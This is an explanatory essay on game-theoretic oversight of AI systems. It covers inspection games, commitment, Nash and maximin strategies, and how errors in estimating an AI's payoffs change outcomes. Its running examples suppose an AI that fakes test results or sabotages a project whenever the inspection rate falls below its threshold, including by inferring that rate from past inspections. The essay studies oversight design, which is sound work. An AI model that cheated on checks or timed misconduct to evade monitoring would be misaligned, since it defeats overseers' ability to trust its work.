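# How equilibrium strategies against an AI depend on correct estimates of its payoffs

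## What does an equilibrium strategy assume about the AI?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what several parties do. A developer, meaning here whoever plans how to treat an AI system, faces such a decision. How closely the developer should watch the system depends on how the system will behave, and the system's behaviour may depend on how closely the developer watches.

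A game, in the technical sense, is a formal model that lists the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The developer can solve the game to find a strategy, but the calculation requires the AI's payoffs, which the developer has to estimate.

### What a payoff is

Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define a payoff as a number for how desirable an outcome is to a player, for whatever reason. Under this broad definition, an AI system's payoffs summarise how it would choose between gambles. They need not equal the rewards it received in training or correspond to any feeling. For example, a system might cheat whenever its chance of getting caught is below one in ten and comply whenever the chance is higher. At exactly one in ten, it is indifferent between cheating and complying. Success is then nine times as likely as getting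 caught, so getting caught must be nine times as bad for the system as success is good. If complying has a payoff of 0, the payoffs for success and getting caught could be +1 and −9, or equally well +10 and −90.

The zero and the scale are therefore arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they represent. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) uses this to rescale every payoff to between 0 and 1 without changing the equilibria. It also means that payoffs can't be meaningfully compared across players. If the developer's payoff for some outcome is −100 and the AI's is +1, it doesn't follow that the developer cares a hundred times as much.

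*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI and its auditor as players in a game. It defines a model as having an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour. This definition avoids the question of whether a language model has preferences, and it doesn't require the model to reason about rewards. However, such an incentive describes the direction in which training pushes the model. It can therefore differ from a textbook payoff, which describes what a player would choose now.

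### Partly opposed interests

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so whatever one gains the other loses. An AI with aims that its developer did not intend need not be in a zero-sum game with that developer. Suppose training has left a coding system with a preference for shortcuts. The system and its developer disagree about shortcuts but may agree about nearly everything else, including that the project should continue and that a long struggle over control would be wasteful. Even where their goals do not overlap, both can lose from a fight.

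Two players have partly opposed interests when some outcomes are better for both of them than others, but they disagree about which outcome is best. This makes deterrence possible, since the AI has something to lose, and may also allow bargains. However, the developer has to work out the AI's payoffs separately, which is harder than in a zero-sum game, where it could find them by reversing the signs of its own.

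### An inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows rules that it has some incentive to break. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications such as arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion and environmental pollution. Many of the models it discusses run over several periods, with fewer inspections than periods, so the inspector has to ration them. A single period is enough to show what the inspector needs to know about the other side.

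In this example, the developer is the inspector. It gives the AI a task, such as writing software, and the AI either complies or cheats, for instance by faking a test result. The developer either inspects the work thoroughly or accepts it. The payoffs below are made up for illustration.

| | AI complies | AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Developer inspects | Developer −1, AI 0 | Developer −11, AI −4 |
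| Developer does not inspect | Developer 0, AI 0 | Developer −100, AI +1 |

The developer loses 1 each time it inspects. It loses a further 10 in repairs if an inspection uncovers cheating, and 100 if cheating goes undetected. The AI gains 1 if it cheats undetected, loses 4 if the developer catches it, and gets 0 if it complies, whether or not the developer inspects.

The players' interests here are partly opposed in the sense just given. Both prefer honest work without inspection (0 and 0) to cheating that the developer catches (−11 and −4), but uninspected cheating is the AI's best outcome and the developer's worst.

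A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. In this game, no pair of definite actions is stable, because one player can always do better by switching. If the developer inspects, the AI does best to comply. But if the AI complies, the developer does best not to inspect, which saves resources. Without inspection, the AI does best to cheat, and if the AI cheats, the developer does best to inspect.

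The way out is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Let the developer inspect with probability p. The AI's expected payoff from cheating is then

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−4) = 1 − 5p,

against 0 from complying. At p = 0.1 cheating is worth +0.5, so the AI cheats. At p = 0.3 it is worth −0.5, so the AI complies. The two actions are equally good when 1 − 5p = 0, which gives the AI's threshold:

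p = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

The threshold is the AI's gain from successful cheating divided by the sum of that gain and its loss from getting caught. It depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain, here 4 to 1, so multiplying both by ten would not change it, which is right if the scale is arbitrary.

### If the developer commits first

Suppose the developer can fix its inspection rate and reveal it before the AI acts, for example by publishing the rate and choosing which tasks to inspect through a random draw that its staff cannot override. Game theorists call this commitment. The player who commits is the leader, and the one who responds is the follower. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the idea as a natural fit for inspections, where the inspector becomes the leader by announcing its strategy and binding itself to it.

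Commitment can benefit a player even when it binds the player to an action it would otherwise avoid. Turocy and von Stengel give the example of an internet provider that can offer high or low quality. Low quality is always cheaper for the provider, so a customer who cannot observe the quality in advance expects low quality and does not buy, and each side gets a payoff of 1. If the provider commits to high quality before the customer decides, the customer buys and each side gets 2.

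The usual solution for games with a leader is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. As Gan and colleagues define it, the leader announces the mixed strategy that gives it the highest payoff, assuming that the follower will play a best response to whatever strategy is announced and, if there are several, will pick the one that is best for the leader.

Applied to the inspection game, the definition splits the developer's options at 0.2:

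- Below 0.2 the AI cheats, and the developer expects −11p − 100(1 − p), or −100 + 89p. At p = 0.1 that is −91.1.
- At 0.2 or above the AI complies, and the developer pays only for inspections, so it expects −p.

The developer does best by committing to the lowest inspection rate that still deters the AI, p = 0.2. The AI then complies, and the developer's expected payoff is −0.2.

At an inspection rate of exactly 0.2, however, the AI is indifferent, and only the tie-breaking rule makes it comply. If it cheated, the developer's expected payoff would be −82.2 instead of −0.2. The rule is almost harmless in this game if the payoff estimates are right, because the developer can inspect slightly more often. At a rate of 0.21, cheating is worth −0.05 to the AI, so it strictly prefers to comply, and the extra inspections lower the developer's payoff by only 0.01. With rates closer to 0.2, the developer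 can get a payoff as close to −0.2 as it likes. Still, the drop to −82.2 is a first sign of how much the developer's payoff can depend on the AI's payoffs.

### If neither side can commit

If the developer makes no announcement, it chooses whether to inspect without a prior commitment, and the AI chooses its action without seeing that decision. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that are each a best response to the other. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players can randomize over their actions.

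Since no pair of definite actions is stable, both players have to mix here. A player who strictly prefers one action will not mix, so each must be indifferent between its two actions. The AI is indifferent when the developer inspects with probability 0.2, as before. For the developer, let q be the probability that the AI cheats. Inspecting gives

−1 × (1 − q) − 11q = −1 − 10q,

and not inspecting gives −100q. These are equal when 90q = 1, so the AI cheats with probability 1/90. The developer's expected payoff is −100/90, or about −1.11, and the AI's is 0.

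The inspection rate is the same as under commitment, but the AI behaves differently, which lowers the developer's payoff by about 0.91. The developer cannot get back to −0.2 by counting on full compliance, because it would then want to skip the inspections to save their cost, and an AI that foresaw this would cheat. Committing to the inspection rate in advance avoids this problem because the developer can no longer skip inspections.

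In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that in two-player games the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. They find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players, which matters if a developer faces several AI systems that respond to one another. Von Stengel, following work by Michael Maschler from 1966, shows the same advantage in his multi-period game. In that game, an inspector does better by committing to the same schedule it would have used in the simultaneous game, because the other party then acts legally as long as inspections remain, instead of randomizing between legal and illegal action.

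In equilibrium, the AI cheats once in ninety times, even though it is indifferent and could comply every time for the same payoff of 0. Turocy and von Stengel explain that an equilibrium can exist only if the AI mixes, since any other rate would give the developer a reason to change its own. They add that the probabilities can also be read as long-run fractions over many encounters in a population. That reading suits a system that handles thousands of tasks: about one task in ninety contains cheating, whether or not the system randomizes on any single task.

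### Whose payoffs set the inspection rate?

Each side's equilibrium probability has to make the other side indifferent, so the other side's payoffs determine it. The AI's payoffs of 0, +1 and −4 therefore give the developer's p = 0.2, and the developer's payoffs of −1, −11 and −100 give the AI's probability of cheating.

If undetected cheating became ten times as harmful to the developer, changing its payoff from −100 to −1,000, the developer would still inspect with probability 0.2 in the Nash equilibrium, and the AI's rate of cheating would fall from 1/90 to 1/990. This is counterintuitive, because one would expect the developer to inspect more. Turocy and von Stengel make the matching point about penalties with a software vendor who inspects a customer. The customer gains 10 by cheating unseen and loses 90 if caught, so the vendor inspects with probability 0.1. The customer cheats with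 probability 0.2, a probability determined by the vendor's own payoffs. A heavier penalty would therefore make the vendor inspect less often but not change how often the customer cheats.

The developer's payoffs matter slightly more under commitment, because they determine whether deterrence is worthwhile. In the game above it clearly is, since the developer's payoff is −0.2 with deterrence and below −82 without it. Once the developer has decided to deter, the rate it needs depends only on the AI's payoffs.

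Agarwal and colleagues arrive at the same structure for language models. In their model a "solver" produces an answer and an "auditor", also an AI, decides whether to send it for closer review. The solver receives a reward r_A if its answer passes as aligned or goes unaudited, and r_M if an audit finds it misaligned. It also draws some extra utility Ω from misaligned answers, for example because earlier training favoured a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance. In the mixed equilibrium the auditor audits with probability

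Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The inspection game above is a special case. Setting Ω = 1 and r_A − r_M = 5 reproduces the AI's payoffs of +1 and −4 and gives an audit probability of 1/5. The solver's probability of giving an aligned answer depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs.

The designer of such a system chooses r_A and r_M but not Ω. Agarwal and colleagues treat Ω as a by-product of training that can change over time. This makes it the awkward term in the formula, because the designer can't calculate the equilibrium audit rate without knowing how strongly the model leans towards misaligned answers in the first place.

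They do not recommend staying at the equilibrium, either. Models that learn by gradual updates may not settle there, and the designer would prefer aligned answers without any audits, which is not an equilibrium when Ω is above zero. They instead propose a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards of both models. In a trial on programming problems with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% relative to the best baseline. The result supports adjusting rewards during training, but the trial did not test whether a model cheats or complies at the rates the equilibrium predicts.

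### If the developer assumes nothing

A developer that distrusts every estimate of the AI can use a maximin strategy, which maximizes its own worst-case payoff. At inspection rate p, the developer gets −p if the AI complies and −100 + 89p if it cheats. The developer's payoff is lower under cheating at every rate, and that payoff rises with p, so the developer should always inspect, which guarantees it at least −11.

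Maximin guarantees the developer only −11, but the likely result is −1, because an AI with the payoffs in the table would comply if it knew that inspection was certain. That is slightly better than the Nash equilibrium's −1.11, though it is five times the loss from committing to inspect with probability 0.2. The developer would get −11 only if the AI cheated knowing it would be caught, accepting −4 when it could have had 0. Maximin protects the developer against an AI that the table rules out, so it is sensible only to the extent that the table might be wrong.

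| Developer's strategy | Inspection rate | AI's behaviour | Developer's payoff | What the calculation uses about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg commitment | 0.2 | Complies | −0.2 | Its payoffs, and that it best-responds to the announced rate, with ties in the developer's favour |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.2 | Cheats with probability 1/90 | About −1.11 | Its payoffs, that it best-responds, and what it expects the developer to do |
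| Maximin | 1 | Anything | At least −11 | Only which actions it has |

### Three separate assumptions

The last column of the table mixes several kinds of claim about the AI, and a result about players' knowledge helps separate them. Brandenburger and Aumann (1995) show in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that two players' beliefs about each other form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, meaning the probabilities the other assigns to the first player's actions. A mixed strategy here is such a conjecture, so neither player has to randomise deliberately. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players may reach an equilibrium without meeting them. They are also demanding, because knowledge implies truth and a developer usually has only estimates.

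For a developer, each condition becomes an assumption about the AI.

An equilibrium strategy assumes that the developer has estimated the AI's payoffs correctly. In the inspection game, the only estimate that matters is the ratio of the AI's loss from getting caught (4) to its gain from success (1). Turocy and von Stengel count payoffs among the "political" features of a model, those most open to subjective judgement, and recommend repeating the analysis with different values to see how much the results depend on them.

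An equilibrium strategy assumes that the AI correctly works out which action has the higher expected payoff and takes it, however small the difference. At an inspection rate of 0.21, complying is better by only 0.05, on a scale where successful cheating is worth 1, but under this assumption the AI still complies every time.

An equilibrium strategy assumes that the AI expects the same equilibrium as the developer. In the simultaneous game, the AI has to expect inspection with probability 0.2, since it would cheat every time if it expected a lower probability. If the developer instead commits to an inspection probability and announces it, the AI no longer has to guess, but it still has to understand the announcement and believe it.

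These assumptions can fail separately, and different failures can produce the same behavior. If the developer announces an inspection rate of 0.3 and the AI cheats anyway, the developer may have overestimated how much getting caught lowers the AI's payoff. The AI may also have chosen badly or thought the announcement was a bluff. A single act of cheating doesn't show which of these happened, but the remedy depends on the cause. A higher inspection rate or a heavier penalty would address the first, while an AI that thought the announcement was a bluff needs evidence that the inspections are real.

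## When does a wrong estimate of the AI's payoffs do no harm?

A wrong estimate of the AI's payoffs does no harm if the AI still takes the action the developer expects, or if the developer's payoff is safe whatever the AI does. Neither condition holds in the inspection game at the recommended rate of 0.2, because the AI is indifferent between cheating and not cheating, and cheating could lower the developer's payoff to −82.2.

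### Dominant actions and strict equilibria

An action is dominant if it gives a player more than any of its other actions, whatever the other player does. Suppose the AI dislikes cheating even when it gets away with it, so its payoff for undetected cheating is −1 instead of +1. Complying still gives it 0, while cheating gives it −4 under inspection and −1 without it. Complying is now dominant, so the developer can stop inspecting and get 0.

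The AI's margin is the amount it loses, in its own payoffs, by choosing its next-best action instead of the intended one. Without inspections, the margin here is 1. If each of the developer's payoff estimates could be wrong by up to ε, the estimated difference between two payoffs could be wrong by up to 2ε, because one estimate could be too high and the other too low. An AI that best-responds therefore complies as long as ε is below half the margin, or 0.5. Since the scale of payoffs is arbitrary, the size of this margin can be judged only relative to the AI's other payoffs, such as the −4 for getting caught.

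A margin shows how large an error can be without doing harm, but not how much damage a larger error would do. If the AI's true payoff for undetected cheating were +0.1, it would cheat every time, and the developer would get −100 instead of 0. Dominance is also uncommon. Tennenholtz (2011) says in *Competitive Safety Analysis* that equilibria in dominant strategies are attractive for someone designing an agent but rarely exist.

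A strict equilibrium in pure strategies depends less on accurate estimates of the AI's payoffs. In such an equilibrium, nobody randomizes, and each player's action is its only best response to the other's. The inspection game has one if the AI keeps its original payoffs and thorough inspections also find ordinary bugs, which is worth 2 to the developer. Inspecting then gives the developer +1 if the AI complies and −9 if it cheats, compared with 0 and −100 for not inspecting. The developer therefore always inspects, and the AI complies because it would lose 4 by cheating.

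The outcome would be the same if the developer had overestimated the AI's loss from getting caught by any amount less than 4. Its estimate of the AI's gain from undetected cheating doesn't matter, because the developer inspects all the work. However, this result depends on the AI expecting the inspection, whereas a dominant action is best for the AI even if it misjudges what the developer will do.

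In a mixed equilibrium the AI is indifferent between the actions it mixes over, so an arbitrarily small error in the estimate of its payoffs can change its behaviour. The developer is then safe only if its own payoff doesn't depend much on what the AI does.

### The guarantee in a zero-sum game

Take a game in which the developer chooses top or bottom, the AI chooses left or right, and the developer's payoffs are as follows.

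| | AI plays left | AI plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays top | 2 | 4 |
| Developer plays bottom | 6 | 0 |

Assume for now that the game is zero-sum, so the AI's payoffs are these numbers with the sign reversed. If the developer plays top with probability p, it expects

2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p against left, and 4p against right.

If the developer plays top with probability p, it expects 6 − 4p when the AI plays left and 4p when the AI plays right. An opponent that wants to hurt the developer will pick whichever is lower. The developer makes the lower payoff as high as possible by choosing p = 3/4, where both are 3. If the AI plays left with probability q, the developer expects 4 − 2q from top and 6q from bottom. The AI makes the higher of these as low as possible by choosing q = 1/2, where both are again 3.

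The two calculations agree because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, state it for a player with payoff function u as

max over own strategies of (min over the opponent's strategies of u) = min over the opponent's strategies of (max over own strategies of u).

The left side is the highest payoff the player can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to. Their common value, here 3, is the value of the game.

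*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a short proof by contradiction that equilibrium and maximin strategies are the same in two-player zero-sum games. In an equilibrium the opponent best-responds, and in a zero-sum game its best response is also the action that gives the player the lowest payoff. The player's equilibrium payoff is therefore the worst case for its strategy. If another strategy had a better worst case, the player could gain by switching to it, so the original pair of strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

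The developer needs only its own payoffs to calculate the 3/4, and the guarantee of 3 doesn't depend on the AI's motives. If the developer wrongly thought that the AI wanted to hurt it, the developer still gets at least 3, although it may miss a chance to get more.

### How the guarantee fails when interests are partly opposed

Now give the AI payoffs of its own and leave the developer's unchanged.

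| | AI plays left | AI plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays top | Developer 2, AI 6 | Developer 4, AI 2 |
| Developer plays bottom | Developer 6, AI 0 | Developer 0, AI 4 |

Tennenholtz attributes this game to Aumann's *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1985). Its only equilibrium is mixed. The developer has to make the AI indifferent between left, which is worth 6p to the AI, and right, which is worth 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p, so p = 1/2. The AI again plays left with probability 1/2, because that probability depends only on the developer's payoffs. Each player's expected payoff is 3.

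The developer's expected payoff is the same as before, but it is no longer guaranteed. At p = 1/2, the developer gets 4 if the AI plays left and 2 if it plays right. Suppose the AI's payoff for bottom and right is 4.1 rather than 4. The AI's expected payoff is then 3.05 from right and 3 from left, so it always plays right and the developer gets 2. If the developer instead plays top with probability 3/4, it gets 3 whichever action the AI takes.

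The equilibrium strategy loses its guarantee because it limits the AI's payoff without protecting the developer's. Hargreaves Heap and Seven distinguish maximin, which protects a player's own payoff, from minimax, which keeps the opponent's best attainable payoff as low as possible. The developer's equilibrium strategy here, p = 1/2, is its minimax strategy, because the AI can get at most 3 against it and can get more against any other p. In a zero-sum game, limiting the opponent's payoff also protects one's own, but here the players' interests are only partly opposed.

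### Is there any reason to play the equilibrium?

The AI can also guarantee itself its equilibrium payoff of 3 by playing left with probability 1/4. Game theorists call a game like this unprofitable, because its equilibrium gives neither player more than they could guarantee on their own.

The case for the equilibrium is that it is self-enforcing, meaning that neither player can gain by deviating from it unilaterally. This would not hold if both players used their maximin strategies. If the developer expected the AI to play left with probability 1/4, the developer could play top every time and expect 3.5 instead of 3. If the AI expected the developer to play top with probability 3/4, the AI could play left every time and expect 4.5. The developer would then want to switch to bottom, for a payoff of 6.

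The economist John Harsanyi generally defended equilibria on these grounds but made an exception for unprofitable games. According to Hargreaves Heap and Seven, he argued in 1966 and 1977 that maximin was the rational choice in those games. They also discuss a game of his from 1964, in which one player can guarantee 1.5 with maximin and expects 1.5 in equilibrium. If that player uses the equilibrium strategy and the opponent deviates, the first player's payoff can drop to 0.4.

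Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler also thought maximin seemed preferable in a game of this type, though they did not know what to recommend. Their discussion is in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972), which is mainly about whether minimax strategies are satisfactory in zero-sum games that the players know by their rules rather than as a table. By 1985 Aumann was more definite, and Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote him as finding it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

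If a developer is unsure of the AI's payoffs, the case for maximin is stronger than the case for the equilibrium strategy in such a game, because the equilibrium strategy adds a risk without offering a higher expected payoff. Maximin's instability is less of an objection than it seems. It shows only that the developer could sometimes get more than 3 by predicting the AI's behaviour, which would require the estimate the developer doesn't trust.

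Experiments suggest that the risk is real, at least with human players. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested two unprofitable games and found that neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, subjects could set the probabilities themselves, and their choices were still far from both predictions. Learning doesn't necessarily bring players to either strategy. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025), in *Learning in unprofitable games*, found that neither the pure equilibrium nor the pure maximin strategy was a stable resting point of the evolutionary and learning processes they studied in a class of games with three actions per player. These results are a reason not to rely on the other side to play its part of an equilibrium. They are a weaker objection to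 a maximin strategy, which protects the player who uses it whatever the other side does.

Unprofitable games are fairly common among small games. Tennenholtz proves that in a two-player game where each player has two actions, with no ties between a player's actions and no dominated actions, a mixed maximin strategy guarantees exactly the payoff its player would expect in a Nash equilibrium. This happens in the example because the AI's equilibrium probability of 1/2, which makes the developer indifferent, is also the probability a wholly hostile AI would use to hold the developer down to 3. *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies* (Pruzhansky, 2011) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the same result with more than two players.

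The theorem doesn't cover the inspection game, where the developer's maximin strategy is pure. That strategy guarantees −11, far below the developer's Nash equilibrium payoff, so the developer has to give up some payoff to be safe against every possible AI.

### Treating every AI as wholly hostile

A developer who is uncertain about the AI's payoffs could stop estimating them and treat every AI as an opponent in a zero-sum game. In the inspection game, such an AI would cheat at any inspection rate, so the developer would always inspect. If the AI would have complied at the lower rate, always inspecting reduces the developer's payoff by 1 instead of 0.2.

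The extra 0.8 works like an insurance premium. Let h be the probability that the AI cheats whatever the inspection rate, and suppose that otherwise it complies at any rate of 0.2 or more. Always inspecting costs an extra 0.8 if the AI complies, but it raises the developer's payoff from −82.2 to −11 if the AI cheats anyway, a saving of 71.2. The two balance when

0.8(1 − h) = 71.2h, or h = 1/90.

If the developer puts the chance of such an AI above about 1.1%, the developer does better on average by inspecting everything. The threshold is this low because an inspection reduces the developer's payoff far less than the harm it prevents would.

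Suppose instead that an inspection costs 40, because engineers have to redo the work, and that detected cheating still costs a further 10. Always inspecting now costs 40, compared with 8 for inspecting at a rate of 0.2, and the break-even probability rises to 40/90, about 44%. In general, the break-even probability is c/(c + s), where c is the cost of inspecting honest work and s is the amount an inspection saves when the AI cheats. A developer can also inspect at a rate between 0.2 and 1, or use other strategies between equilibrium and maximin.

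Assuming that the AI is hostile does the most harm when the safe action is to refuse to deal with it. Suppose a developer can either give the AI a project, with no way to check the result, or cancel it. Honest work gives the developer 10 and the AI 2, sabotage gives the developer −5 and the AI 1, and cancelling gives both of them 0. The AI prefers honest work, so the developer would get 10 by going ahead. A developer that assumes hostility expects sabotage, so it cancels and gets 0. Cancelling would be right only if the probability of sabotage were above two thirds.

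The zero-sum assumption also rules out bargains, because it implies that no outcome is better for both sides than another. A developer relying on it would see no reason to offer the AI a reward for honest work, even if the AI valued the reward highly and the developer lost almost nothing by giving it.

Ismail shows that a very small danger can trigger this kind of loss. He starts from an unprofitable game in which the two players can guarantee themselves 3 and 4, then gives each a third action called "trick". If one player uses it, that player gets 0 and the other gets −ε, a tiny loss. If both use it, both get 0. The original actions now guarantee only −ε, so the maximin strategy for each player is to use the trick, which guarantees 0. But a player who expects the other to keep to the original equilibrium has no reason to use the trick, since doing so would yield 0 instead of 3 or 4, so the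 original equilibrium is still an equilibrium of the new game.

But maximin doesn't always sacrifice the gains from cooperation. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a game with three actions for each player in which two maximin players each get 6.125, more than the 5.75 they would each get in the only equilibrium. The maximin strategy guarantees 5.5, while the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2.5. They prove that such cases persist under small changes in the payoffs, but so do cases in which an equilibrium is better for both players than maximin. When each player has only two actions, two maximin players can never both do better than in every equilibrium.

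Their favourable comparison also assumes that both sides use maximin, but a developer controls only its own strategy. Before treating an AI as hostile, the developer can at least compare the payoff this guarantees with the payoff it would get from an AI that wants to cooperate. These payoffs are 0 and 10 in the project example. With inspections that take few resources, they are −11 and −0.2, but the developer loses only 1 by being cautious if the AI is willing to comply.

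## How can a small payoff error cause a large loss?

If the developer inspects at the recommended rate of 0.2 but has slightly underestimated what the AI gains from cheating, the AI cheats every time.

### A gain of 1.1 instead of 1

Let the AI's true gain from undetected cheating be 1.1, while the developer still believes that it is 1. The AI's threshold is then

1.1/(1.1 + 4) = 1.1/5.1 ≈ 0.216.

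The developer commits to 0.2, which is now too low. At that rate cheating is worth

0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.08

to the AI, against 0 from complying. The AI therefore cheats, and the developer gets −82.2 instead of the −0.2 it expected. A developer that knew the true gain would have inspected at a rate just above 0.216 and paid about 0.22, so preventing a loss of 82 would have cost it less than 0.02.

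The opposite mistake causes only a small loss. In the table below, the AI's true gain is 1, and the developer commits to the rate that would be optimal if its estimate of that gain were correct.

| Developer's estimate of the gain | Inspection rate | AI's response | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.111 | Cheats | −90.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.184 | Cheats | −83.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.1998 | Cheats | −82.2 |
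| 1 | 0.2 | Complies | −0.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.216 | Complies | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.333 | Complies | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | Complies | −0.5 |

The developer loses 0.3 if it overestimates the gain fourfold, but 82 if it underestimates the gain by just 0.1%, which is almost as much as it loses by underestimating it by 10%.

Because of this asymmetry, overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. If the estimate is equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low, the developer's average payoff is about −42. Reducing the error to 0.1% in either direction raises the average only to about −41. It helps more to add a safety margin by inspecting somewhat more often than the estimate implies.

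Errors about the penalty work the same way. If the AI loses 3.6 when caught and the developer believes it loses 4, the true threshold is 1/4.6, or about 0.217, so the AI again cheats at 0.2.

### Why the developer's payoff jumps

The developer commits to the lowest inspection rate that still deters the AI, which leaves the AI indifferent between cheating and not cheating. The AI's highest attainable payoff changes gradually around that rate, but its best response jumps from always cheating to never cheating as the rate rises. The developer's payoff jumps too, because the developer does much worse when the AI cheats.

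This also happens in games other than the inspection game. For each of the AI's actions, the developer's mixed strategies that make that action a best response form a set with flat sides, like a polygon, because expected payoffs are linear in the developer's probabilities. The developer's payoff is also linear within the set, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. Each corner is either a pure strategy of the developer or a point where the AI is indifferent between two or more actions. So if the optimal commitment is unique and involves randomizing, it leaves the AI indifferent.

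Gan and colleagues warn of this jump in games with a leader. The follower can switch to a response that is much worse for the leader if its payoffs change slightly, if its choice is slightly suboptimal, or if it is slightly wrong about the leader's strategy. For example, an AI that takes the inspection rate to be 0.19 when it is 0.2 expects to gain 0.05 by cheating. Gan and colleagues construct a game, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, in which the follower may choose any response close to its best one. The leader's ordinary optimal commitment then has a guaranteed payoff at least 0.25 lower than that of the best strategy against such a follower.

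Without commitment, the mixed Nash equilibrium also leaves the AI indifferent, but it barely changes when the gain rises to 1.1. The inspection rate rises from 0.2 to 0.216, the AI still cheats once in ninety times, and the developer still expects −1.11. The danger is that the developer keeps inspecting at 0.2 against an AI that has worked out this rate, for instance from a long record of past inspections, and so cheats every time. An AI that wrongly expected a rate of 0.216 would have no reason to cheat every time.

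### A bound on regret

If every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one, then in an equilibrium of the estimated game, no player could gain more than 2ε in the true game by changing its own strategy. Game theorists call this possible gain the player's regret.

The proof is short. Let u be a player's true expected payoff and û the estimated one, and hold the opponent's strategy fixed. An expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs for single outcomes, so u and û also differ by at most ε. If s is the player's equilibrium strategy in the estimated game and a is any alternative, then

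u(a) ≤ û(a) + ε ≤ û(s) + ε ≤ u(s) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because s is a best response in the estimated game. The other two steps use the limit on the error.

In the inspection game ε is 0.1, so regret can be at most 0.2. An AI that complies at an inspection rate of 0.2 gives up 0.08 by not cheating, which is well within that bound. The bound limits the AI's gain from switching to cheating but not the developer's resulting loss, which is 82 here.

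In a zero-sum game, the developer would lose whatever the AI gained by switching, so the 2ε bound on the AI's gain would also limit the developer's loss. When their interests are only partly opposed, a small payoff error can cause a large loss, because an action that is slightly better for the AI can be far worse for the developer.

### Which payoffs need accurate estimates?

The 2ε bound depends on the single largest error, even if that error concerns an outcome that hardly ever occurs. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, who credit the standard bound to Karl Tuyls and colleagues, prove a tighter one. They weight each error by the probability that the opponent plays the action concerned. For the developer, the bound becomes

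regret ≤ 2 × max over i of (sum over j of q_j × |error_ij|),

where i is one of the developer's actions, j is one of the AI's, and q_j is the AI's equilibrium probability of playing j.

For example, suppose the developer really loses 109 instead of 100 when the AI cheats undetected. The largest error is 9, so the standard bound on the developer's regret is 18. But the AI cheats only one time in ninety in the Nash equilibrium, so the weighted error is 9/90 = 0.1 and the new bound is 0.2. The developer's actual regret is 0.08.

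A still tighter version accounts for the direction of each error. A player regrets its strategy only if it underestimated an alternative or overestimated the strategy it chose. In this example, that version gives exactly 0.08.

Lanier and colleagues needed these bounds because the payoffs in their games come from simulators of network attacks and defences, and estimating a single payoff takes many simulator runs. They simulate the payoffs that matter most to the equilibrium and predict the rest with a trained model. They deliberately leave some payoffs inaccurate, which makes the standard bound nearly useless.

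Every bound held in all 240 runs on three artificial games with 21 strategies per player, where the true payoffs were known, after allowing for the equilibrium solver's small error. The bound that uses the direction of errors overestimated the true regret by a median factor of 2.3, compared with 11.4 for the standard bound.

They also count how many payoffs must be simulated so that errors in the rest don't affect regret. All of each player's strategies have to be simulated against every strategy the opponent uses in equilibrium. This requires simulating 80 of the 441 strategy pairs if each player uses two of its 21 strategies, and 360 if each uses twelve. Accurate estimates are therefore most valuable for outcomes that one player could cause by deviating alone.

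These results concern regret, and most of their games are not zero-sum. Lanier and colleagues define an equilibrium's exploitability as the larger of the two players' regrets and present it as a limit on how far an attacker can exploit the defender's strategy. This limits the attacker's gain, but not the defender's loss. In the inspection game with a true gain of 1.1, inspecting with probability 0.2 and cheating once in ninety times has an exploitability of about 0.08, yet the developer's payoff falls from −1.11 to −82.2 if the AI switches to cheating every time.

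The bounds hold whatever caused the payoff errors, but the experiments cover only sampling noise and the prediction model's mistakes. More simulation reduces both, but it would not correct a simulator whose designers had given the attacker the wrong goals. A developer estimating an AI's payoffs faces a problem closer to that one.

### Equilibria that disappear

In the inspection game the equilibrium moves slightly when the AI's payoffs change. In other games an equilibrium can vanish altogether.

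In the earlier example, a developer can either hand a project to an AI or cancel it. The developer gets 10 if the AI works honestly and −5 if it sabotages the project, and both sides get 0 if the developer cancels. If the AI gets 2 from either honest work or sabotage, there is an equilibrium in which the developer goes ahead and the AI works honestly, because neither can do better by switching. If the AI instead gets 2.01 from sabotage, this equilibrium disappears, because the AI would sabotage any project it received. The developer cancels in every remaining equilibrium and gets 0 instead of 10. A developer that relied on the old equilibrium and went ahead would get −5.

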